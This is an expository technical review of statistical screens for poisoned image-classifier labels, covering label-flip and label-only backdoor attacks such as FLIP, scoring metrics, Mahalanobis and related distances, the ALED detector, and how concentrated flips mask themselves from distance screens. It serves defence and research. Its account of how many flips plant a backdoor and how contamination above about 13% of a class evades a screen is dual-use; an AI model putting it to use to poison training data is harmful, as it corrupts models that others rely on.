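# Detecting poisoned training labels with Mahalanobis distance, Wasserstein distance and related statistical screens

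## Poisoned labels, natural errors and how a screen is scored

Label poisoning is the deliberate mislabelling of a machine-learning model's training data. In image classification, the people who supply the labels are often not the people who train the model, and a malicious supplier can change the model's behaviour without altering any images. Some defences use statistics to look for poisoned labels before training. A distributional screen gives each image or group of images a suspicion score based on how poorly it fits its labelled class. Two measures used in such screens are Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from a point to a class average in units of the class's own spread, and Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another.

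A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it labelled images and adjusts the numbers so that its predictions match the labels more often. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes training more generally as a search through a set of candidate functions for the one that disagrees least with the given labels. This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are true, so if some are wrong, it pushes the classifier to match those too.

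Much of the evidence on label poisoning comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes such as truck, deer, dog and cat. Researchers train on 50,000 of them, 5,000 from each class, and test on the rest. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so results on them may not hold for a working archive of photographs or scans.

### What an attacker can do with labels alone

*Label sanitization against label flipping poisoning attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019) describes label flipping as the special case of data poisoning in which the attacker controls the labels of some of the training points. A label flip changes an image's label from the right class to a wrong one and leaves the image unchanged.

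The simplest version is the untargeted flip, in which the attacker changes the labels of images drawn at random from any class. The two-class case shows why this attack is surprisingly weak. Suppose each label flips with probability η, and take a candidate function whose true error rate is r. It disagrees with the labels when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong, which happens at a rate of (1 − η)r + η(1 − r), or η + (1 − 2η)r. As long as η is below one half, this rate rises with r, so the function with the lowest true error rate also has the least expected disagreement, and with enough data the learner should still find it. Diochnos calls this property preserving the order of the hypotheses. Real networks with ten classes and finite data don't follow the formula exactly, but the result is similar in practice. The US standards institute, NIST (2025),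 notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attacker may need to flip a large share of the labels to degrade a whole model, and that such indiscriminate attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures.

A targeted flip attack relabels images from one chosen source class as one chosen target class, which concentrates the wrong labels in the target class. An image's assigned class is the class its label names, rightly or wrongly, and the contamination rate of an assigned class is the share of its images that flips have put there. In CIFAR-10, 1,500 flips change 3% of the training labels. If the attacker scatters them at random, each class receives about 150 mislabelled images, a contamination rate of about 3%. If the attacker instead relabels 1,500 trucks as deer, trucks make up 23% of the images labelled deer, 30% of all trucks carry a wrong label, and the other eight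 classes are clean. NIST considers label flipping an effective targeted attack when the attacker controls the labels, so research on targeted poisoning mostly studies attackers who don't.

A more ambitious attacker installs a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary pictures but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a picture contains a hidden pattern, called the trigger. In the classical method, from 2017, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and changes their labels, so that the model learns to associate the two. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can install a backdoor without altering any training images. Its attack, FLIP, selects a set of label flips that creates this label-only backdoor. The victim's model then responds to the trigger even though none of its training images contained it.

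The attack is also reproducible. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 labels flipped by FLIP. When they added the trigger to the 1,000 test pictures of trucks, the model classified 99.73% of them as deer, averaged over three training runs. The attack success is this share of triggered source-class test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell from 92.57% to 89.47%. Jha and colleagues had reported an attack success of 99.8% and an accuracy of 89.87% for the same configuration. Three points of accuracy is a real loss, but an owner who has only trained on the poisoned labels has no clean figure to compare with and would probably think 89% was normal.

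Attack success also needs a baseline. Dey and Islam's clean-label model classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, because dogs and cats look alike at this resolution.

FLIP's attack success rises steeply with the number of flipped labels. In the original experiments it was 12.4% with 150 flips, 54.9% with 300, 87.2% with 500 and 99.4% with 1,000. Random flips from truck to deer needed roughly ten times as many labels to plant the backdoor, so FLIP's effectiveness comes mostly from its choice of images to relabel. Even in the truck-to-deer attack, some of its flips involve other classes. Of the 1,500 flips that Dey and Islam counted, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 carried the label deer, with the rest scattered across other classes.

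The near-perfect figures, however, come from favourable conditions, including a trigger that spreads a faint wave over almost the whole picture. With a trigger that changes only three pixels, 1,500 flips reached 29.9%, and on Tiny-ImageNet, another standard benchmark, the wave trigger reached only 57%. Attack success was about 40% when the victim adapted only the last layer of a large pretrained network instead of training a small one from scratch. Dey and Islam could not reproduce the published result for a third trigger, a small patch (32.4% against 99.9%), but they stamped it in one corner, while the original experiment used all four. The attacker does not need to know the victim's exact network, since labels that Jha and colleagues prepared against one small network still achieved 98% attack success on a different one.

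Jha and colleagues describe two ordinary settings in which an attacker could have the access FLIP requires. In the first, crowd-sourced annotation, anonymous workers label images for small fees, and their work is noisy enough that a colluding group could go unnoticed. In the second, a shared model's outputs serve as labels for training a new one.

A label flip puts the wrong label on an authentic image. Clean-label poisoning instead alters the image and keeps the label correct, so a person who checks the labels by eye will pass every one of them, and any evidence of the attack is in the pixels.

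### Labels that nobody meant to get wrong

Authentic images are often mislabeled even without an attacker. Diochnos lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and failed sensors among the causes. A natural label error is a wrong label that nobody intended.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measured how many labelling errors a normal labelling process produces. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each CIFAR-10 training image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote among the three was wrong 9% of the time. Across 50,000 images, that 9% is about 4,500 wrong labels, three times as many as the FLIP attack needs. CIFAR-10's official labels are much more accurate. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) confirmed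 errors in 0.54% of its test labels, compared with an estimated average of at least 3.3% across ten benchmark test sets.

Most experiments simulate natural error with random flips, but Wei and colleagues found that paid workers mainly confused each class with one or a few similar classes. They mixed up trucks and automobiles at rates of roughly 25 to 30%, far above other pairs, and chose "automobile" more often than "truck". A targeted flip produces the same kind of pattern, so the pattern of errors doesn't distinguish an attack from honest mistakes.

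### Ten images and five numbers

Researchers usually test a screen on data where they already know which labels are bad, often because they planted the bad labels themselves. In the invented example below, a screen has scored ten images labeled "deer", three of them wrongly. The last three columns in each row show the result if an auditor flags that row and every row above it.

| Rank | Suspicion score | What the picture shows | Label | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
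|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | truck | wrong (attacker's flip) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 8.4 | close-up of a deer's ear | right | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 7.7 | horse | wrong (worker's mistake) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 6.0 | deer in fog | right | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 5.2 | deer behind a fence | right | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 4.9 | truck among trees | wrong (attacker's flip) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
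| 7 | 3.3 | deer | right | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 2.8 | deer | right | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 2.1 | deer | right | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1.6 | deer | right | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of flagged images whose labels are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong labels that the auditor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of correct labels that the auditor flags. An auditor who flags the top three rows catches two of the three wrong labels, so precision and recall are both 0.67. The auditor also flags one of the seven correct labels, so the false-positive rate is 0.14.

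When bad labels are rare, a screen with a low false-positive rate can still flag more good labels than bad ones. On 50,000 images with 1,500 bad labels, a screen with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 1,350 bad labels and 2,425 good ones, so its precision is 36%. With only 50 bad labels, the same rates give a precision below 2%. Low precision is also normal in practice. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag 275 suspicious labels in the CIFAR-10 test set, and human reviewers confirmed 54 of them as errors, a precision of 20%. The average across their ten datasets was 51%. The false alarms included unusual but correctly labelled pictures, such as an airplane photographed from inside the cockpit.

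Precision, recall and false-positive rate all depend on how far down the ranked list the auditor checks. One summary of the whole ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the cutoff moves down the list, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad label scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The table contains 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one bad and one good label. The screen scores the bad label higher in 17 of them, so its AUROC is 17/21, or about 0.81. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

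The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is usually computed as the average of the precision values at the rows where a bad label appears. Here that is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3, or 0.72. Random guessing gives an AUPRC near the share of bad labels in the data, which is about 0.3 for this table but would be only 0.03 if 3% of labels were bad. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that share.

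Correcting the ranking can affect AUROC and AUPRC differently. Swapping rows 2 and 3, so that the horse outranks the deer's ear, raises AUROC to 0.86 and AUPRC to 0.83. Swapping rows 5 and 6 instead also raises AUROC to 0.86, but raises AUPRC only to 0.76. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in general, correcting a mistake between neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount wherever it occurs, but raises AUPRC more when it is nearer the top.

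Researchers disagree about whether to trust AUROC or AUPRC. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that the ROC curve can mislead readers when positives are rare, as in the 5% example above. McDermott and colleagues reject the stronger, now widespread claim that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They argue that the choice should depend on how the ranking will be used. For label audits that seems to favour AUPRC, because limited time and data mean an auditor can inspect or delete only the examples at the top of the list. But they also warn that AUPRC favours improvements in subgroups where positives are common. A screen tuned on it could therefore get better at finding bad labels in one heavily contaminated class and neglect classes with only a few each.

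AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely on real rankings. In Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat attack, a standard label-error finder called Confident Learning reached an AUROC of 0.959, and a simpler comparison of each image with class averages reached 0.951. But Confident Learning's AUPRC was only 0.353, compared with 0.727 for the simpler method. Nearly all the good labels are easy to rank below the bad ones, and these easy cases dominate AUROC, while an auditor cares most about the ranking among the few thousand most suspicious images.

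### Misfit and intent

Whichever metric is used, a suspicion score measures how badly a label fits its image, not why. In the table, the truck at rank 1 is an attacker's deliberate flip and the horse at rank 3 is a worker's mistake. If the causes were swapped, every score would stay the same. Dey and Islam count only deliberate flips as bad labels when they measure how many planted flips a screen retrieves. Applying that rule to the table lowers the precision of the top three rows from 0.67 to 0.33 without any change to the screen.

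Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan (2025), in *Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors*, make the same point about tables of personal data. An income that is off by a few hundred dollars might be a typo or an attempt to get over a loan threshold, and a wildly wrong figure might come from someone who misunderstood the form. They conclude that neither the size of an error nor its effect on a model's output is enough to establish intent, so an investigator needs another signal. The paper is a research agenda rather than an experiment and doesn't deal with images, but its reasoning applies to them fairly easily. For image labels, the extra signal would most likely have to come from outside the images, such as records of which worker submitted which labels and when.

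## Mahalanobis distance from an image to its assigned class

The simplest distributional screen turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and measures how far that list lies from the average for the image's assigned class. Ordinary distance is a poor measure here, because a class varies more in some directions than in others. A gap of 3 might be routine along one feature while a gap of 1.5 is bizarre along another. Mahalanobis distance allows for this. Its square is

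D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the image's list of features and μ is the class average, so x − μ lists the image's deviations from that average. Σ is the covariance matrix, a square table with each feature's variance within the class on its diagonal and, everywhere else, a number for how strongly two features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, is the many-feature version of dividing by a variance. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product comes out as a single number.

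For a class with two unrelated features, an average of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25, the formula reduces to x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25. An image at (3, 0) scores 9/4 = 2.25, and an image at (0, 1.5) scores 2.25/0.25 = 9. The second image is half as far from the average in ordinary distance, but its score is four times as high.

An auditor needs a model of the class to judge whether 9 is a high score. The usual choice is a Gaussian, which is bell-shaped in every direction. For a Gaussian class, D² follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. With two features, the share of correctly labelled images that score at least t is e^(−t/2), which is 32% for t = 2.25 and 1.1% for t = 9.

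The off-diagonal entries of Σ also affect the score. Suppose both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. An image at (1.5, 1.5) then scores 2.5, while an image at (1.5, −1.5) scores 22.5. An auditor who checked one feature at a time would miss the second image, because each of its values is unremarkable on its own.

### Running the screen

The auditor first passes every image through a neural network and keeps the outputs of one inner layer. Dey and Islam used the small version of DINOv2, which produces 384 features per image. DINOv2 is a public frozen encoder, meaning a network trained beforehand on other data and never given the labels under audit. The choice of network strongly affects the result.

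Next the auditor usually compresses the features into a smaller number of combinations, say 20, and computes μ and Σ for each class from the images that carry its label. These include any mislabelled images, which distort the average and spread that the screen relies on. The auditor then scores each image against its assigned class and flags those above a chi-square cut-off.

Only 1% of a Gaussian class should exceed a cut-off of 9.21 for two features, 37.6 for 20 and about 451 for 384. The image at (0, 1.5) therefore just passes at the 1% level, but it fails at the 5% level, where the cut-off is 5.99. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class, a 1% cut-off would flag about 50 images in each class and 500 overall even if every label were right and every class perfectly Gaussian, so a flag at this level is only a reason to look at the image.

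Compression also makes wrong labels easier to detect. In a Gaussian class, the scores average one point per feature, and their standard deviation is the square root of twice the number of features. That is 2 for two features and about 28 for 384. If a wrong label adds 20 points to a score, the increase is ten standard deviations with two features but less than one with 384.

### A bad fit, or a better fit elsewhere

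An image can fit its assigned class poorly and still be correctly labeled. In the invented example below, all four images are labeled "deer". The deer class has the same average and variances as in the first example above, and a truck class has the same variances but an average of (8, 0).

| Image | Features | D² to deer | D² to truck | Deer minus truck | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
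| ordinary deer | (1, 0.25) | 0.5 | 12.5 | −12 | −0.2 |
| close-up of a deer's ear | (0, 1.5) | 9 | 25 | −16 | −0.8 |
| truck | (5, 0) | 6.25 | 2.25 | 4 | 6.2 |
| boat | (2, 3) | 37 | 45 | −8 | 0.8 |

The correctly labelled ear is farther from its assigned class than the mislabelled truck is, so it looks more suspicious by distance alone. Subtracting the distance to the truck class reverses the order, because the ear is even farther from the truck class than from the deer class, while the truck is close to the truck class.

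Dey and Islam's score is a comparison of this kind, but it doesn't use covariance. It is the image's similarity to the best-matching class average minus its similarity to the average of its assigned class. In the two attacks for which they report the figure, about 92% of the CIFAR-10 training images scored exactly zero because their assigned class was the best match. An image of a deer's ear labeled as a deer would also score zero, however strange it looked, as long as deer was its nearest class.

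Comparing distances across classes can miss the boat image because it belongs to neither class. No other label in the data fits it better, so only the plain distance singles it out. When a label flip moves an image between two classes in the dataset, another class does fit better, which makes comparison the more natural tool against poisoning. Plain distance is better suited to finding images that shouldn't be in the dataset at all.

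The last column is a compromise, relative Mahalanobis distance, which *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes as a proposed fix for the plain score. It takes the image's distance from its assigned class and subtracts its distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all the images, whatever their labels. This removes most of what makes the image unusual in the dataset as a whole and leaves what makes it unusual for its label. In the example, the truck scores well above the other three images, but the boat's score falls almost to that of an ordinary deer.

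### One covariance per class, or one for all

So far the two classes have had the same spread. Real classes may differ, so the auditor has to choose between fitting a covariance to each class and fitting one for all of them. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a shared covariance. The method subtracts the class average from each training image's features, pools the deviations from all classes, and computes a single Σ. On CIFAR-10, the estimate uses 50,000 images instead of the 5,000 in each class.

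Their argument for sharing starts from how an ordinary classifier works. Multiplying out D² for a class c gives

xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

If Σ is the same for every class, the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x is too, so it cancels in any comparison between two classes. This leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which the last layer of a standard neural classifier also computes for each class. Because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a classifier of this form, Lee and colleagues concluded that the features of a trained classifier might follow such Gaussians. This is not certain, because a classifier can have this form even when its features are distributed very differently.

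Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the assumption that all classes share one covariance implausible. Standard classifiers separate classes largely by angle, so each class's features stretch out from the origin in a different direction. Müller and Hein measured the mismatch in three large networks. In SwinV2, the average squared relative gap between a class's own variance and the shared variance was 0.26, or a typical gap of about 50%. In a vision transformer with a different training recipe, it was 0.05, or about 22%.

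A mismatch like this makes a label screen's false-alarm rate differ between classes. If a class has twice the shared variance in each of two features, a cut-off meant to flag 1% of its correct labels will flag 10% of them. In a class with half the shared variance, the same cut-off will flag only 0.01% of correct labels, and mislabelled images will also be more likely to fall below it.

Separate covariances avoid this, but they need more data per class and can make scores hard to compare between classes. Dey and Islam found that comparison problem with SPECTRE, a backdoor defence that fits a separate covariance to each class. In their dog-to-cat attack, 1,499 of the 1,500 flipped images were labelled "cat". When they removed the 2,728 highest-scoring images across the whole dataset, 2,372 came from other classes, and recall was 0.233. Removing the same number from the cat class alone raised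 recall to 0.805. SPECTRE is more elaborate than a plain Mahalanobis screen, but any score calibrated separately for each class carries the same risk. Chi-square percentages would make scores comparable between classes only if the Gaussian model fitted every class equally well.

Separate covariances also complicate the comparison with other classes, because Mahalanobis distances to a very broad class tend to be small. Suppose a single feature has average 0 and variance 1 in a narrow class, and average 10 and variance 100 in a broad one. An image at 2 has a D² of 4 from the narrow class and only 0.64 from the broad one, but the Gaussian density there is higher for the narrow class because the broad class spreads its probability over a much wider range. To account for this, the auditor adds the logarithm of Σ's determinant (a measure of the class's overall volume) to each D², which gives 4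 for the narrow class and 5.2 for the broad one.

### How many images a covariance needs

A covariance matrix for 384 features has 384 × 385 / 2 = 73,920 free entries. The deviations of n images from their average span at most n − 1 dimensions, so with fewer than 385 images, the class always appears to have no spread in at least one direction. Σ then has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance can't be computed.

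With exactly 385 images, Σ can be inverted, but the screen is still useless. If the auditor fits Σ to those images and then scores the same images, each one scores 384²/385, or about 383, whether its label is right or wrong. This happens because the covariance has enough free parameters to fit every image at the same distance from the mean.

Scores for new images are instead too high when the covariance is estimated from too few images. For Gaussian data, the average score is too high by a factor of about (n − 1)/(n − d − 2), where n is the number of images used for the estimate and d is the number of features. With 384 features, the factor is a tolerable 1.08 for 5,000 images. For 500 images it is 4.4, and a chi-square cut-off would reject practically every new image.

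Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, simulated outlier detection with two clusters of normal points and one cluster of outliers, increasing the number of dimensions. At 1,000 dimensions with 1,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 0.5. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 0.8.

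The simulation is a harsh case because 1,000 points are one too few to invert a class's own covariance in 1,000 dimensions. The gap was much smaller on real images. When Szyc and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100, a similar set with other classes, as the unfamiliar data, their best local-density method scored 0.932 and the Mahalanobis method scored 0.905. The two methods scored nearly the same on most of the study's easier comparisons.

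There are three common ways to cope with too few images. One is to replace the inverse of the covariance matrix with a pseudo-inverse. *Igeood* (2022) describes this as the usual practice for Lee and colleagues' method, because the covariance matrix is often not invertible. A pseudo-inverse ignores every direction in which the fitted images did not vary, so being unusual in one of those directions does not increase a new image's distance.

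Another is shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix, typically one that gives every feature the same variance and no correlations. No direction then has zero variance, so the inverse exists, but the score also moves closer to ordinary distance. In the first example, a blend with 10% of the simpler matrix changes the variances from 4 and 0.25 to 3.81 and 0.44. The score of the image at (0, 1.5) drops from 9 to 5.1, while that of the image at (3, 0) rises only from 2.25 to 2.4.

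The remaining option is to reduce the dimension before fitting. With 20 features, the covariance has only 210 free entries, and a class of a few hundred images is enough to estimate them. The usual method, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It is a good choice only if those directions are also the ones that let the distance detect poisoned labels.

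### Why the distance works on deep features, and when it stops working

Most of the evidence for the distance comes from a different task, detecting test images unlike those a classifier was trained on. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10 images mixed with photographs of house numbers. The distance alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the classifier's confidence. Their main reported figure, 0.991, also required a small adjustment to each test image and a combination of scores from several layers, and they tuned both using house-number images.

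They scored each test image against its closest class. That works for detecting house numbers but would not work for detecting flipped labels, because a clear photograph of a truck is close to the truck class whatever its label is. A label screen has to measure the distance to the assigned class, so these figures don't apply to it.

Kamoi and Kobayashi asked why the distance did so well on the original task despite its implausible assumption. They wrote D² as a sum over the principal directions of the covariance, D² = Σᵢ yᵢ²/λᵢ, where Σᵢ denotes summation, yᵢ is the image's deviation along direction i and λᵢ is the variance in that direction. When λᵢ is tiny, even a slight deviation along direction i adds a lot to D².

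They then split the 512 directions of a CIFAR-10 network's features into the nine with the most variance and the other 503. Classifying images with only the top nine gave 94.1% accuracy, the same as using all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But the 503 low-variance directions were better for detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.881 for the top nine and 0.893 for ordinary distance. A version of the score that measured distance from the average of all the images, regardless of class, did as well as the original, at 0.939.

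This is a problem for using the distance to check labels. A score that ignores classes gives an image the same value under either label, so it can't detect a flip. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested strange and manipulated images, not mislabelled ones, but their results suggest that the property behind the distance's reputation does little to catch a truck labelled "deer". The truck is a normal picture, and its position along the directions that separate trucks from deer reveals the wrong label. If so, using PCA to keep only the high-variance directions should weaken a label screen only slightly, even though it would ruin a detector of strange images.

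In *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped at random and plotted its features in two dimensions. Correctly labelled images of a class clustered together, and the mislabelled ones lay scattered outside the clusters, which is the pattern a distance screen needs. But random flips are the easy case, because the mislabelled images come from all over the data and don't form a cluster of their own.

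Müller and Hein studied cases where the distance fails. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and tested it on NINCO, a set of unfamiliar ones. With the SwinV2 network, the detector wrongly accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images. With the vision transformer that had better-behaved variances, it accepted 31.3%, although that network was the less accurate classifier. Müller and Hein attributed much of the failure to the lengths of the feature vectors. In a high-dimensional Gaussian class, nearly all vectors should have about the same length, but SwinV2's varied widely within and between classes. Images with short vectors got low suspicion scores whether they were familiar or not. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the detector often missed these supposedly easy cases. A label screen might miss a nearly blank scan with a wrong label for the same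 reason.

They fix this by dividing each feature vector by its length before computing anything else, which keeps its direction and discards its size. This improved detection consistently across 44 networks. It also reduced SwinV2's variance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12, while the transformer that already had a low mismatch stayed at 0.05. The step takes almost no computation, and Dey and Islam already apply it to their features. The Gaussian model fits the normalized features better but still not exactly, so the chi-square percentages are still approximate.

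### ALED, a detector for medical images

*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents ALED, which models classes as Gaussians to find wrong labels in medical images. ALED starts from a network trained on the suspect labels and takes the features just before the final layer. It then projects them onto the line between the two class averages and some random directions (two by default).

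In this small space, ALED fits a separate Gaussian to each class with a robust method that relies on the most tightly packed part of the class. It then computes the likelihood of the image's features under the given label and under the alternative label, averages each over ten rounds of fitting, and flags the image if the average is more than twice as high under the alternative.

Mahalanobis distance enters ALED only through the Gaussian densities. For a single fit, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is half of

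D²(given) − D²(alternative) + ln(|Σ(given)| / |Σ(alternative)|)

where |Σ| is the determinant. ALED is therefore a comparison between classes, and it never tests D² against a chi-square cut-off. When both classes have the same spread, its threshold of two amounts to flagging any image whose D² to the given class exceeds its D² to the alternative by 1.39. In the deer example it would flag the truck and pass the ear and the boat. Its results are evidence for Gaussian comparison in a few well-chosen directions, and say little about the plain distance screen.

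Chaudhry and colleagues tested ALED on four small medical datasets, each reduced to two classes, with 5% of the labels flipped at random. The table compares ALED with Confident Learning, the label-error finder that Dey and Islam also tested, and gives averages over three runs with a DenseNet pretrained on other images.

| Dataset | Confident Learning: recall | Confident Learning: precision | ALED: recall | ALED: precision |
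|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 42.3% | 94.2% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 28.9% | 100% | 90.7% | 96.3% |
| RetinaMNIST (retinal photographs) | 14.2% | 25.5% | 46.9% | 32.2% |
| BreastMNIST (breast ultrasound) | 0% | 0% | 7.4% | 28.6% |

On every dataset where Confident Learning found any wrong labels, ALED found at least twice as many, and on the X-rays and blood cells most of its flags were correct. It did poorly on the retinal photographs and nearly failed on the ultrasound dataset, which had only 546 training images and so about 27 wrong labels to find. These results come from only three runs, and the standard error on some recall figures is above 10 points.

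ALED's advantage also comes partly from where each method sets its threshold. Chaudhry and colleagues note that Confident Learning often has an AUPRC similar to ALED's, which means it ranks the images about as well but flags too few of them. An auditor who works down a ranked list might find the two methods much closer than they appear in the table.

Flagging more labels helped the final model. In an experiment repeated 50 times with 10% of the X-ray labels wrong, each method removed suspect images before the model was retrained. Cleaning with ALED cut test errors by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% for Confident Learning and 13.5% for a variant of it that works on features.

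The results depend heavily on pretraining. When the same DenseNet started from random weights, ALED's precision fell from 84.1% to 56.8% on the X-rays, and it fell to 13.8% on the retinal photographs. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks produce more nearly Gaussian features, and they acknowledge that the Gaussian assumption often fails in practice. ALED also handles only two classes at a time, so a ten-class dataset would need ten one-against-the-rest runs. Every wrong label in these tests was a random flip, so the tests don't show how well ALED would work against someone who chose which labels to change.

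## When the class average and spread are computed from poisoned data

An auditor who has no checked labels must estimate each class's average and covariance from the suspect images themselves. Images with flipped labels pull the class average towards them and widen the class's spread in the direction where they lie, so the screen divides their distance by a larger number. Both effects lower their scores, which statisticians call masking. The opposite error, swamping, occurs when the distorted estimates make correctly labelled images look like outliers.

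### How a cluster of flips hides itself

One feature is enough to show masking. Suppose the correctly labelled images of a class have average 0 and variance 1. Flips make up a share ε of the class, and all of them sit at a distance δ from the honest average. The average of the whole class is then εδ, so each flipped image deviates from it by (1 − ε)δ. The variance of the whole class is

(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)δ² = (1 − ε)(1 + εδ²)

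where the first term on the left is the honest images' own spread and the second comes from the gap between the two groups. Dividing the squared deviation by this variance gives the flipped image's score:

D² = (1 − ε)δ² / (1 + εδ²)

When a very large class contains a single flipped label, ε is practically zero and the score is δ², which grows without limit as δ grows. For any larger ε, the score levels off as δ grows and never exceeds (1 − ε)/ε.

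| Contamination rate | Score at δ = 3 | Score at δ = 5 | Score at δ = 10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0% | 9.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 | none |
| 3% | 6.9 | 13.9 | 24.3 | 32.3 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 23% | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

With one feature, a cut-off of 6.63 on the squared Mahalanobis distance flags 1% of a clean Gaussian class. When the class mean and variance are computed with the poisoned images included, a tight cluster of those images can score at most (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the class. This maximum falls below the cut-off once ε exceeds 1/7.63, or about 13%. Above that rate the screen cannot flag the cluster, however far its images are from the correctly labelled ones.

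Real flips don't all sit at one point, so some will score above the ceiling and others below it. But when a screen uses a class's own average and covariance, the average score across the class always equals the number of features. With one feature, flips that make up 23% of the class therefore can't have an average score above 1/0.23, or about 4.3.

The same example can produce swamping. At 23% contamination and δ = 5, the class average moves to 1.15 and the variance rises to 5.2. If the class is "deer" and the mislabelled examples are trucks, an unusual but genuine deer at −3 now scores 3.3 and the trucks score 2.9. Estimates from clean data would have given 9 and 25. An auditor who noticed that no score reached 6.63 and lowered the cut-off to 3 would flag this deer and pass every truck.

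Few deer are that unusual, so the trucks would still rank near the top. With more features, they are much less likely to. Suppose there are 20 features and trucks differ from deer in only one of them, again by 5. With estimates from clean data, trucks average 44 points and deer 20, and the AUROC is above 0.99. With estimates from the contaminated class, the averages are about 21.9 and 19.4, while individual scores vary by about 6 points in either direction. The AUROC falls to about 0.6, not much better than guessing.

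Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, measured how poisoned images changed a class's average and spread on CIFAR-10. Each poisoned image carried a trigger as well as a wrong label. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class moved the average feature vector by about 8% of its length and raised the largest singular value, which measures spread along the class's widest direction, by 85%. Adding poisoned planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value by 35%. The features came from a network trained on the poisoned data, which had learned to respond to the trigger, so wrong labels without a trigger might distort a class less.

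### Why 3% of the data can be 23% of a class

The ε in the formula is the contamination rate of one assigned class, not of the whole dataset. For 1,500 random flips across CIFAR-10, the ceiling in each class is about 32. The flips in each class come from the nine other classes, so they don't form a single cluster.

FLIP's flips are much more concentrated. In the dog-to-cat attack that Dey and Islam ran, the 1,499 flips into "cat" made up about 23% of that class, which puts the ceiling at 3.3. In the truck-to-deer attack, flips made up about 20% of "deer". FLIP doesn't require this concentration. It ranks images across the whole training set and gives each chosen image whichever wrong label its optimization selects, and most of those labels happen to be the same.

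An auditor therefore can't treat a low overall error rate as a reason to trust the ordinary covariance.

### Trimming

The simplest remedy is to compute a provisional average, discard the images farthest from it, and recompute the average and spread from the rest. In the one-feature example with 23% contamination and δ = 5, discarding the farthest 20% of the class removes most of the trucks and only a few deer. Trucks then make up about 4% of the remaining images, and a truck's score rises from 2.9 to about 12, well above the cut-off.

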